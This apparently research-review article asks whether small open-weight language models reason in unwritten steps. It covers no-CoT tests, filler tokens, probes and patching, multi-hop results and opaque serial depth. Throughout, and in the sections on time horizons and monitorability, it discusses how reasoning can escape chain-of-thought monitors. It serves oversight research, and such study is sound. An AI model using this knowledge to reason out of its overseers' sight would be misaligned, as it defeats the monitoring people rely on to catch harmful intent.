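# Do small open-weight language models reason in hidden steps that interpretability tools could miss?

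## What is opaque reasoning, and how do researchers look for it?

Opaque reasoning is computation of several dependent steps that leaves no trace in a language model's text. A language model predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. When a problem takes several steps, the model can write them out before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought (CoT). It can also give only the answer. Given "42 + 20 − 15 =", a model may produce just 47, where most people would first add 42 and 20 to get 62 and then subtract 15. The 62 is an intermediate result, a value that a later step needs. If the model computed 62 first, it did so in the numbers that pass through the network, and a reader of the output would see no sign of it.

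Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, use this sum as an example of what they call mental math. They drew numbers at random from 0 to 100 and had Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta, give the answer in one token. On problems of the form A + B − C, the model was right 93.2 percent of the time. Llama-3-8B has eight billion parameters (the numbers that training sets), which makes it small by current standards, meaning here roughly one to ten billion parameters. It is also open-weight, so anyone can download the parameters and inspect its internal computations.

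Researchers use several names for opaque reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) calls it invisible reasoning, and *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls it implicit reasoning. Hagendorff (2025) writes of "reasoning leaps" between single tokens, such as the jump from the end of a mathematical expression to its result. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes such unwritten reasoning from encoded reasoning, in which a model writes its steps down in a form that a human reader cannot decode or does not notice.

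### Why unwritten steps matter for oversight

Much of the interest in opaque reasoning comes from a proposal to supervise AI systems by monitoring their chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers use an automated monitor to read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of intended misbehaviour. The developer could then block the action or look at it more closely. The position paper has some forty authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere.

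Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why this might work. The first is that models tend to think out loud even when they do not have to, though training could weaken this habit. The second and stronger reason is that a hard task needs working memory, and the design of today's models forces any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps to pass through the written text at some point. They add that people can understand this text by default, because models learn to write from human language.

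The position paper acknowledges that the necessity argument covers only tasks too long for the network to handle internally. On shorter tasks, a chain of thought can look harmless while the reasoning that matters happens outside the written text, and some dangerous acts may need little reasoning. The argument covers fewer tasks as models do more internally. The paper therefore recommends testing how well models reason without writing anything, for example in a single run of the network.

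### How a transformer answers 42 + 20 − 15

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network built from a stack of similar layers. The model's software cuts text into units called tokens, and each run of the network from the input to a prediction of the next token is called a forward pass. Llama-3 has a single token for each number in the example, so the prompt "42 + 20 − 15 =" becomes six tokens, not counting spaces. Mamidanna and colleagues note that the Qwen and Gemma families split numbers into single digits, which makes the same experiment harder to run on them.

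The network first looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each token. The vectors are long: *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a model of the Llama type with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. From here on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the update in two parts. Leaving out some rescaling, if x is the vector that enters a layer, then

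x′ = x + attention(x), and the vector that leaves the layer is x′ + MLP(x′).

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head scores how relevant every earlier position is to the current one, turns the scores into weights, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current vector. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) transforms the information at each position separately. In the example, attention can carry 42 and 20 to the same position, where an MLP can compute a new value from them. Because both blocks only add to the stream, a value that one layer writes stays available to later layers unless something overwrites it.

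After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at each position by a fixed matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. This step is called unembedding. The scores at the final position determine the answer. Attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones, so the position of "20" has access to 42 but not to the later 15, and only the final position has access to the whole problem. If "47" scores highest there, the model outputs it. The software then appends the new token to the prompt and runs the network again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

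There are three places in this machinery where the unwritten 62 could sit.

It could arise across the layers at one position. Attention would bring all three numbers to the final position, where a middle layer would compute 62 and a later layer would subtract 15.

Opaque reasoning could be spread across the positions of the prompt. For example, an early layer could add 42 and 20 at the position of "20", and a later layer could copy the result, 62, to the final position. The architecture allows this, and *All for One* tests whether it happens.

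The computation could also happen while the model reads or writes text that doesn't describe it. For example, a model may reach 47 internally while it is still writing an explanation. Researchers also insert filler tokens, such as dots or a count from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer. These contain no information about the problem but give the network more positions to compute in.

Pan and colleagues say filler tokens add computational depth. That seems wrong if the filler is fixed in advance. Information in the network moves up through the layers and forward along the token positions, but never from a late layer back to an early one. A late layer's result can reach the early layers only through a newly chosen token. A row of identical dots can't carry that result, so it allows more parallel computation but not a longer chain of sequential steps.

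Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, make this distinction exact. They measure the length of the longest chain of dependent operations between one readable point and the next, however much work happens in parallel. Users of the measure must decide what counts as readable. The paper suggests asking whether a person can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that point alone, and whether training pushed what appears there to resemble human writing. Ordinary text passes both tests. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* uses the measure as a proxy for how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without putting it into words. A latent-reasoning model feeds its own vectors back into the first layer in place of words, so its number of layers doesn't limit its opaque serial depth.

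### Three claims that need different evidence

Reports of hidden reasoning often run together three claims.

The weakest claim is that the steps are not in the text, which anyone can check by reading the output. If the model printed only "47", the claim is true regardless of what the model computed internally.

A stronger claim is that the network computes the steps, meaning that it forms something equivalent to 62 and the answer depends on that value. Output alone cannot establish this, because a network can reach 47 without forming 62. For example, it could take 15 from 20 first and add the remaining 5 to 42, or combine all three numbers at once.

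Reasoning can be opaque even if interpretability tools can find its steps, because a computation that is absent from the text can still be easy to read from the residual stream. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat internal vectors as unreadable for the purpose of their count, but they note that existing tools might decode even the vectors that a latent-reasoning model passes to itself. To show that a tool has missed a step, a researcher needs separate evidence that the step occurred. If a tool finds no 62, the model may never have formed one, or it may have stored it in a way that the tool does not read.

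### The rival account: shortcuts

The main alternative to opaque reasoning is pattern matching, in which the model relies on shortcuts. A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answer on familiar problems without computing the intermediate results. The simplest kind is recall, where the model has seen the question together with its answer. Pan and colleagues describe a related kind in factual questions, where the model associates the first item directly with the last and so can skip the link between them.

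Arithmetic allows subtler shortcuts. In 42 + 20 − 15, the last digits show that the answer ends in 7, and a rough estimate puts it in the forties. A model could combine these two facts to get 47 without computing the intermediate sum, 62. Another shortcut that the survey describes is to ignore order and treat a problem as a bag of numbers and signs. A model that did this would give the same answer for 42 + 20 − 15, which is 47, and 15 − 20 + 42, which is 37.

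A high score on one type of problem is weak evidence that a model has a general method. Mamidanna and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B, which is reliable on A + B − C, got only 29.6 percent of A − B + C problems right, though the two forms are about equally hard for a person working from left to right. They suspect that the model doesn't apply consistent logic to the second form. Llama-3.1-8B, a later version of the same size, reached 97.7 percent on that form, so eight billion parameters are enough for the task.

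The two accounts can both be true. A model might add the first two numbers using a collection of rough rules and still use the result in a genuine second step. It is therefore useful to ask whether the second step depends on the result of the first, however the model produced it.

### How a no-CoT test works

Researchers measure what a model can do without written reasoning by using a no-CoT test, in which it must answer immediately. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, describes the full procedure. The prompt tells the model to reply with only the number, without words or reasoning. Ten example questions, each followed by just its answer, come before the real question. The experimenter also starts the model's reply with "Answer:" so that the model has to give the answer next. If a company's interface does not allow this, the experimenter puts the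 word at the end of the question. To test the effect of filler tokens, the experimenter adds a count from 1 to some number N after the problem and tells the model in the instructions that the count gives it extra space to process the problem.

The instruction not to reason in writing is not enough on its own. Singh, Le and colleagues, in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, gave it to two versions of Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The Instruct version still produced about 24 tokens of reasoning on average, and the Thinking version, which its developers had trained to reason at length, produced about 575. Even 24 tokens are enough to write "42 + 20 = 62". The cleanest design is in *All for One*, where the whole answer is a single token, so the model produces it in a single forward pass. A model that splits numbers into digits needs two passes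 to write 47, and in the second pass it already has the 4 as input.

Another concern is that a model may have memorised the answers. Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5, a frontier model from Anthropic, solved 80 to 90 percent of the problems in several well-known competition sets without writing out any working, and that its success rate was unrelated to the problems' difficulty. This suggests memorisation, since a model that was solving the problems should fail more often on the hard ones. Greenblatt therefore used 907 more obscure competition problems, on which success fell smoothly with difficulty, and 3,000 random arithmetic expressions of five to seven operations each.

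Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, point out that no-CoT tests measure how much a model could do without writing out its reasoning, not how much hidden reasoning it does in ordinary use. They regard their estimates as a lower bound, partly because a forced short answer is an odd situation for a model trained to think at length. Even a high no-CoT score supports only the claim that the reasoning steps are not in the text. To learn more about those steps, researchers have to examine the model's internals.

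### Tools for looking inside

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's internal computation into algorithms that people can understand, and divides its methods into those that observe the network and those that intervene in it. The logit lens, probes and sparse autoencoders, as described here, are methods of observation, while activation patching and ablation are interventions.

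The logit lens turns a vector from a middle layer into token predictions, as if the network ended there. The researcher applies the model's own final rescaling and unembedding to the vector and reads off the highest-scoring tokens (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, 2026). In the example, it would show whether "62" appears in an earlier layer than "47". In Llama-3-8B, Mamidanna and colleagues saw the correct final answer emerge clearly among the top three tokens around layer 24 of 32. The lens needs no training, but it assumes that middle layers store values in the same format as the last one.

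A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a chosen value from a model's internal vectors. In the example, a researcher would run thousands of sums through the model, save the vector at one position and layer each time, and train the probe to predict A + B. If the probe predicts well on new sums, the vector contains information about A + B, but the model may not use it, as Baherwani and colleagues caution about their own probes. A linear probe can also succeed when the model hasn't computed the sum, because if the vector holds 42 and 20 separately in a simple linear code, the probe can add them itself.

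In activation patching, researchers replace one of a model's internal vectors with one from a run on another input and check whether the output changes as predicted. Suppose a researcher suspects that the vector at the position of "20" in 42 + 20 − 15 holds the sum of the first two numbers. She runs the model on 32 + 30 − 15, where the first two numbers also sum to 62, and copies the vector from the position of "30". She then pastes it in at the position of "20" during a run on 42 + 20 − 15. If the vector carries the sum and the rest of the network uses it, the answer stays at 47. If it carries only the second number, the model should compute 42 + 30 − 15 and answer 57.

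Ablation removes part of the computation to test whether the model's accuracy depends on it. The researcher sets a component's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measures how far accuracy falls. The choice of average determines which information is removed. Mamidanna and colleagues replaced the vector at each position with its average over many problems that had the same token at that position. The vector for "20" then still represents 20 but holds no information about the 42 before it.

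A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a vector as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given input. Researchers use it because a single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding the original vector accurately and penalises it for using many features at once, in the hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable thing. Zhang and colleagues say the list is usually 16 to 128 times as long as the vector, so a vector of 4,096 numbers would have between about 65,000 and 520,000 features. The reconstruction is never perfect, and whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild is missing from the list.

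All of these methods need the model's internal vectors, and patching and ablation also need permission to overwrite them. Companies that sell access to their largest models normally return little besides text. Compute matters too, because each patch needs its own forward pass. Trying every layer and position for a six-token sum in a 32-layer model takes 192 passes for one pair of problems. Small open-weight models are therefore the practical choice for people outside the large laboratories who want to check what a model computes beyond its written chain of thought, or when it writes none. Researchers still have to test separately whether the same mechanisms operate in the far larger systems that Korbak and colleagues have in mind.

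## How much can models solve without written working, and how does size matter?

Small models answer short sums well without written working, as Llama-3-8B does on A + B − C, but word problems are much harder for them. The usual test is GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems from OpenAI that each take two to eight steps of arithmetic. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, gave 800 of these problems to two small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and to the larger Qwen-2.5-32B. In the no-CoT test, the prompt asked for the answer directly, with a limit of 32 tokens. In the CoT test, it asked for step-by-step working, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Kurtulush repeated both tests on 800 problems from MATH, a collection of school competition problems, and raised the limit for direct answers to 64 tokens.

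| Model | Layers | GSM8K, no-CoT (%) | GSM8K, CoT (%) | MATH, no-CoT (%) | MATH, CoT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13.8 | 73.6 | 4.7 | 63.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 23.1 | 91.1 | 16.8 | 84.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 64 | 39.9 | 93.8 | 31.9 | 87.3 |

Qwen-2.5-7B solves nine in ten of the grade-school problems with written working, but fewer than one in four without it. Llama-3.1-8B solves about one in seven without written working. Qwen-2.5-32B has more than four times as many parameters as Qwen-2.5-7B, and its scores without written working are a little under twice as high.

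Accuracy without working also drops as problems get longer. Kurtulush sorted the GSM8K problems by the number of calculations in the reference solution. Without working, Qwen-2.5-32B solved about 54 percent of those with one to three calculations, 18 percent of those with four to six, and one of the 14 that needed seven or more. With written working, its accuracy stayed above 91 percent in all three groups. On MATH, Kurtulush used the number of equations as a rough stand-in for steps, and accuracy without working fell as that number rose in all three models.

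MATH mixes algebra with geometry, counting and number theory, so its scores are a loose guide to how well a small model solves an equation such as 3x + 5 = 20 without written working. A separate no-CoT score for simple algebra is hard to find for models of this size.

### Requested and forced answers

A 32-token limit rules out a full solution, but a model could still fit in one or two calculations. This is a practical concern because many models write out their reasoning even when told not to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how often this happens in 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. In one condition, they asked for a final answer without working. In another, they forced a final answer by writing its opening into the model's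 reply and allowing at most 16 more tokens.

When the researchers simply asked for a direct answer on GSM8K, 43 percent of the replies ran past 16 tokens. The rate ranged from 0 to 100 percent between models and was 27 percent for a Llama model with eight billion parameters. A language model judge found a reasoning step in 63 percent of the long replies. Most of the other long replies only added text, such as a restatement of the question. A third of the replies were still long even when the models were told not to show working "under any circumstances".

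These stray steps raise the score. On MATH-500, a sample from MATH, long replies were right 38.0 percent of the time, compared with 17.7 percent for forced answers to the same questions. Models also wrote more on harder questions, where a no-CoT test should be most informative.

Forced accuracy barely depended on the wording of the prompt. Across six versions, the average on GSM8K stayed between 22.8 and 25.1 percent. Kurtulush's three models averaged 25.6 percent, so the looser 32-token limit in that study probably did not inflate its scores much, though the two studies used different models.

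The choice of method also affects conclusions about size. Ariel and colleagues tested whether larger models gain more from written working, using eight series of models, each from one developer and in several sizes. On MATH-500, larger models gained more in seven series when the researchers requested a direct answer, but in only four when they forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks, larger models gained more in six series when a direct answer was requested and in all eight when it was forced. Researchers who only request a direct answer can therefore mistake a change in how much models write for a change in how much they compute internally.

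Among the models in the panel, each extra point of accuracy on forced answers to MATH-500 went with about one extra point of gain from written working. So models that can solve more without writing still benefit from writing, at least until their CoT scores approach 100 percent.

Including example questions with answers but no working in the prompt, as Greenblatt does, is an easy way to reduce long replies. With five examples, the share of long replies on GSM8K fell from 43.7 to 4.0 percent.

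### Memorised test problems

GSM8K and MATH have been public since 2021, so their questions and answers are probably in the training data of every recent model. Kurtulush checked for memorisation with GSM-Symbolic, a test that keeps the structure of GSM8K problems but changes the names and numbers. A model that had only memorised the answers would fail it. Most of the ability carried over to the changed problems. No-CoT accuracy fell from 23.1 to 19.2 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 39.9 to 30.4 percent for Qwen-2.5-32B, and rose slightly from 13.8 to 14.1 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

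Kurtulush concludes that memorisation does not explain the gap between CoT and no-CoT scores, and the figures support this. But some of the Qwen models' apparent advantage in unwritten reasoning may come from familiarity with the test. On the new problems, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's lead over the 7-billion one shrinks from 16.8 points to 11.2, and the smaller Qwen model's lead over Llama-3.1-8B shrinks from 9.3 points to 5.1. Kurtulush also cites earlier work in which larger models benefited more from memorised test answers. If that holds here, memorisation can look like an effect of size on reasoning.

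No one has run a comparable check on MATH for these three models. However, their accuracy falls steadily as the number of equations rises, unlike the pattern that pointed to memorisation in Opus 4.5. This makes wholesale memorisation unlikely, though a model could still have memorised some of the easier problems.

### Long expressions of random numbers

Random expressions avoid the problem, because nobody has published their answers. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt generated 3,000 expressions from whole numbers between −99 and 99, with five to seven operations each. One of them is

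(77 − (−56)) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × (−68))),

where // means division rounded down to a whole number. The innermost product is −805, the division gives −27, and the next multiplication gives 1,836. Three subtractions then lead to 2,034. Five of the six operations form a chain in which each needs the result of the one before, and only 77 − (−56) can happen at any time.

Greenblatt tested each model with the problem alone, with the problem written out ten times, and with the problem followed by a count from 1 to 100 as filler. The table gives the share of expressions each model solved, for a selection of the models.

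| Model | Plain (%) | Ten copies (%) | Filler to 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.2 | 15.5 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8 | 42.7 | 42.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 59.8 | 58.7 |

The scores differ by a point or two between Greenblatt's tables, probably because some runs used only 600 of the expressions. In a longer run, for example, Haiku 3 solved 6.1 percent of the plain problems.

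The 17 models in this comparison include no open-weight model with one to ten billion parameters. The two open-weight models included, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, are far larger and solved only about one in six problems. A small model would probably do no better, but that is an untested guess.

Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models, but Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are its small, medium and large lines. Their 4.5 versions scored 12.5, 36.8 and 46.8 percent respectively, which is consistent with larger models scoring higher. Haiku also improved between versions, from about 5 percent for Haiku 3 to 7.8 percent for Haiku 3.5 and 12.5 percent for Haiku 4.5. That improvement came from either training or a larger model.

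A model may score low on these expressions because it fails at a single hard step, not because it fails at long chains. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested large models on individual operations and counted an answer as correct only if its first 15 significant digits were right. Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B got 64.4 percent of the additions right but only 18.2 percent of the multiplications. With as much reasoning as it could use, it got 92.0 and 64.2 percent. The numbers in Greenblatt's expressions are shorter, but a chain of multiplications soon produces long ones.

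Greenblatt's second test has 907 fairly easy competition problems. About 600 come from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle schools, and many of these need some basic algebra followed by arithmetic. Most of the rest come from Hungarian high-school contests. One problem is to count the ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. Opus 4.5 gave the correct answer, 105, without written working when the prompt contained five copies of the problem.

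Without written working, Haiku 3 solved 9.7 percent of this set, GPT-4.1 solved 20.2 percent and Opus 4.5 solved 45.2 percent. With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6 percent, so it solved about half as many problems without writing as with it. For Qwen-2.5-7B on GSM8K, the proportion is about a quarter, but the comparison is rough because the two sets differ in difficulty.

### Repeats, filler tokens and a possible threshold

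Repeating a problem raised Opus 4.5's score on the expressions by 13 points, even though the repetition adds no information. This is probably because attention only carries information forward, so the whole problem is available to every position only in the second copy.

Filler helped Opus 4.5 almost as much, and its content made little difference. On the competition problems, a count to 300, a row of dots and 300 words of dummy Latin each raised the model's score from 45 percent to 50 or 51 percent. Longer filler was not always better, since a count to 1,000 gave a lower score on the expressions than a count to 100.

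On the expressions, repeats and filler moved Qwen3-235B's and DeepSeek-V3's scores by about a point up or down, which is within the range of chance. GPT-5.2 gained 8 points from repeats but nothing measurable from filler.

Greenblatt suggests that models benefit from repeated problems only above a fairly sharp capability threshold, and that the benefit is roughly the same for every model above it. The benefit from filler seems to increase more gradually with capability, then levels off at the same size. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024. Whether a model is above the threshold roughly tracks its plain no-CoT score, but there is no exact cutoff score.

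The expressions alone do not establish this. None of the 17 models scored between 17 and 25 percent on the plain problems, so a sudden jump and a gradual rise in that range would look the same. Greenblatt relies on the wider range of models tested on the competition problems. Both test sets also involve a lot of arithmetic, and Greenblatt says the extra positions may help only with arithmetic.

If the threshold exists, small open models probably fall below it. Filler before the answer would then not help them unless someone trained them to use it, and a test with filler would not reveal hidden capacity that a test without filler had missed.

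### Time horizons

Percentages are hard to compare between test sets, because they depend on how many hard problems each set contains. Greenblatt therefore also expressed no-CoT ability as a time horizon, the length of time that a person needs for problems which the model solves half the time. The method fits a curve of the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p(t) is the model's success rate on problems that take a person t minutes, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as problems get longer. At t = h the formula gives one half. Greenblatt put the horizon of Opus 4.5 at about 3.5 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every nine months. Once a model was past the threshold, repeats lengthened its horizon by a factor of about 1.3.

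The human times are the weak point because they don't come from timing students. Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 read each problem and estimate how long it would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students. If all the estimates are too high by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same. The trend would be wrong if the error grew with difficulty, since better models solve harder problems.

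Greenblatt considers time-horizon estimates below half a minute unreliable and left out GPT-3.5, Haiku 3 and Haiku 3.5 for that reason. Small open models may well fall in the same range, where accuracy is a better measure than time horizon.

The figures for frontier models have risen quickly. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an account of its tests on frontier models before release. According to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Technology), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems without written working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with at most about six minutes for all models the institute had tested before. On Greenblatt's trend, a horizon of 3.5 minutes in December 2025 would have grown to about nine minutes a year later, so GPT-6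 Astra appears to be far above the trend, though Greenblatt and AISI used different problems. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

A separate analysis, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, supports the same direction but shows how uncertain such estimates are. It tested the model on 31 sets of short-answer tasks, from mathematics to puzzles, and confirmed that the model produced no hidden reasoning tokens. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly everything in several sets, which left little information for fitting the curve. The raw estimate was 150 minutes. The analysts then added ten imaginary sets of very long tasks, on which they assumed a score of zero, and the estimate fell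 to 19 minutes. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour.

GPT-6 Astra solved 77 percent of 897 competition problems that appear to come from Greenblatt's set, and adding a count to 500 as filler raised its score by about 12 points. It solved 97 percent of GSM1k, a newer set of problems written to resemble GSM8K, but only 31 percent of the sudokus. Its success rate also falls slowly as tasks get longer. With the imaginary tasks included, its horizon for 80 percent success is only about a minute and a half. A horizon of 20 or 40 minutes therefore does not mean that the model can reliably do everything a student does in less time.

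### Chains of facts

Researchers have also studied unwritten steps with questions that chain facts, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" A model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Each step is called a hop, and the intermediate answer, 86, is called the bridge.

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) looked for both hops inside LLaMA-2, an older model family from Meta, at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The bridge in each question is a named entity, such as a person or place. In a question about the president of the country with a given anthem, for example, the bridge is the country. To test the first hop, the researchers checked whether the model's internal vectors pointed to the bridge. To test the second, they slightly strengthened this internal recall and checked whether the model's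 answer moved closer to the one it gives when the question names the bridge.

Evidence for the first hop became stronger with model size, but evidence for the second did not. In the 7-billion model, strengthening the bridge had the expected effect in at most 64 percent of cases, where chance would give 50, and larger models did no better. The rate varied widely by type of question, however. For questions about the founder of a person's undergraduate university, it was above 80 percent at all three sizes. The smallest model could already make the second hop for some facts, and a tenfold increase in parameters did not extend this to the rest.

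In 2024, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* found a similar pattern in models' scores on the questions themselves. It tested 41 models, including open ones with 2 to 123 billion parameters, on questions chosen to make guessing from associations difficult. In every family, larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones. The best performers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, succeeded on only about 8 percent of the questions.

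Frontier models have since done much better than this. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt built a new set of two-, three- and four-hop questions, on which always picking the most common answer would score below 5 percent. One of the longer questions asks for the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7 percent of the two-hop questions and 3.9 percent of the three-hop ones. Claude Opus 4 reached 31 and 7 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro 60 and 34 percent. Every model scored at or near chance on the four-hop questions.

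The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were measured with filler, a count to 300 placed after the question. Without it, their two-hop scores fell to 17 percent for Opus 4 and 46 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. The Gemini result is less certain because users can't switch off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply and marked any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but the model may still have done some reasoning that wasn't visible.

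Performance in these results does not always follow model size or generation. Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5, which beats it on the mathematics problems. Scores also depend heavily on how well a model knows the facts. When Greenblatt restricted the two-hop questions to better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31 to 52 percent. In another version, the prompt listed all the facts in tables, so the model only had to look them up. With repeats, Opus 4.5 then answered two- and three-hop questions perfectly and four-hop questions correctly more than 75 percent of the time. GPT-6 Astra answers lookup questions of up to ten hops without error. Models can evidently follow more hops than their scores on remembered facts suggest, and they are often worse at recalling facts than at connecting them.

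Models find it easier to add several remembered facts than to chain them. Opus 4.5 was right 85.7 percent of the time when asked for sums such as an atomic number plus someone's age at death. Its accuracy fell to 7.3 percent when it then had to name the element whose atomic number was that sum. The model can look up the two facts in parallel, but it needs their sum before it can look up the element.

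The LLaMA-2 result, from early 2024, is the most direct evidence about small models. It is still an open question whether newer models with seven or eight billion parameters have a stronger second hop.

### Is parameter count the right measure of scale?

The scores above rise with size within a family, but they differ almost as much between models of similar size. Qwen-2.5-7B beats Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and MATH although it has fewer parameters and fewer layers. This gap is more likely due to training than to grouped-query attention, a design in which several attention heads share part of their computation to save memory. Kurtulush suspects that this design reduces Llama's capacity, but the Qwen-2.5 models use it too.

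Models of similar size have also become better at solving problems without written working. In the 2021 paper that introduced GSM8K, a six-billion-parameter model trained to give only the final answer solved 5.2 percent of the problems, compared with 20.6 percent with written steps. Qwen-2.5-7B, which is barely larger, solves 23.1 percent without working, or 19.2 percent when the numbers in the problems are changed. Both results are roughly four times the 2021 model's score without working.

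An OpenAI study proposes a better yardstick. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, report that lower perplexity in a base model goes with better no-CoT reasoning. A base model is a language model after its main training on text, before its developers tune it to follow instructions. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts new text. For a text of N tokens,

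perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens) ).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely tokens. More parameters, more data, better data and better training methods all lower perplexity. Comparisons are fair only on the same text, and only if the models split it into tokens the same way or the researcher corrects for the difference.

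Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can instead make a model better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. They treat both abilities as imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, and expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models improve. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that base-model perplexity and no-CoT ability are strongly correlated, and asks all frontier laboratories to publish both.

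If the relationship holds for small models, better data should let them solve more without written working, even at a fixed size. A seven-billion-parameter model that predicts text as well as an older 30-billion-parameter model should score close to it on no-CoT tests. The improvement since the six-billion-parameter model of 2021 fits this but doesn't prove it, since the later model may also have seen more problems like those in the test. A correlation among frontier models may not hold for small ones. Lower perplexity comes partly from factual knowledge, which helps with chains of facts but does little for random arithmetic.

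Architecture also matters, because training can teach a small model to use its layers better but cannot add layers or lengthen the longest chain of operations in a forward pass. The two Qwen models in Kurtulush's comparison differ in depth (28 layers and 64) as well as size, and the experiment doesn't show which difference produced the higher score. Total parameter count is also misleading for Qwen3-235B, which uses only about 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for any one token.

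GPT-6 Astra may be an even clearer case. draganover cites a news report that it is a looped transformer, a network that passes its vectors through the same layers several times before predicting a token. Looping adds serial depth without adding parameters. Wang and colleagues list some architectural changes, along with lower perplexity, among the things that improve no-CoT reasoning. A small model with looped layers could therefore be able to take more unwritten steps than an ordinary model several times its size.

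## How many steps in a row can a small model take in one forward pass?

The number of layers in a model limits how many dependent steps it can take before it produces a token. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, each with one attention block and one MLP, so a value can pass through at most 64 blocks in a row. If every step of reasoning takes at least one block, the model can take at most 64 dependent steps. The real number is probably much lower, because one step may need several blocks. For example, attention has to bring 42 and 20 together before the model can add them.

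A wider model has longer vectors, so each layer can compute more values at once, but those values can't depend on each other. In 42 + 20 − 15, a wide layer could compute 42 + 20 and an unrelated sum at the same time, but if the model uses 62 as an intermediate result, it has to subtract 15 in a later layer. Like filler tokens, extra width lets a model do more work in parallel but not take more steps in a row, which requires more layers.

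### Measuring the longest chain

Counting layers is a rough measure, because designers disagree about what makes up a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues base their measure, opaque serial depth, on circuit depth from complexity theory. A circuit breaks a computation into gates that each do one simple operation on at most two numbers. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A circuit that adds 42 and 20 and then subtracts 15 has depth 2.

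Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only depth 3, because a circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. A sum of n numbers needs depth log₂ n, rounded up to a whole number.

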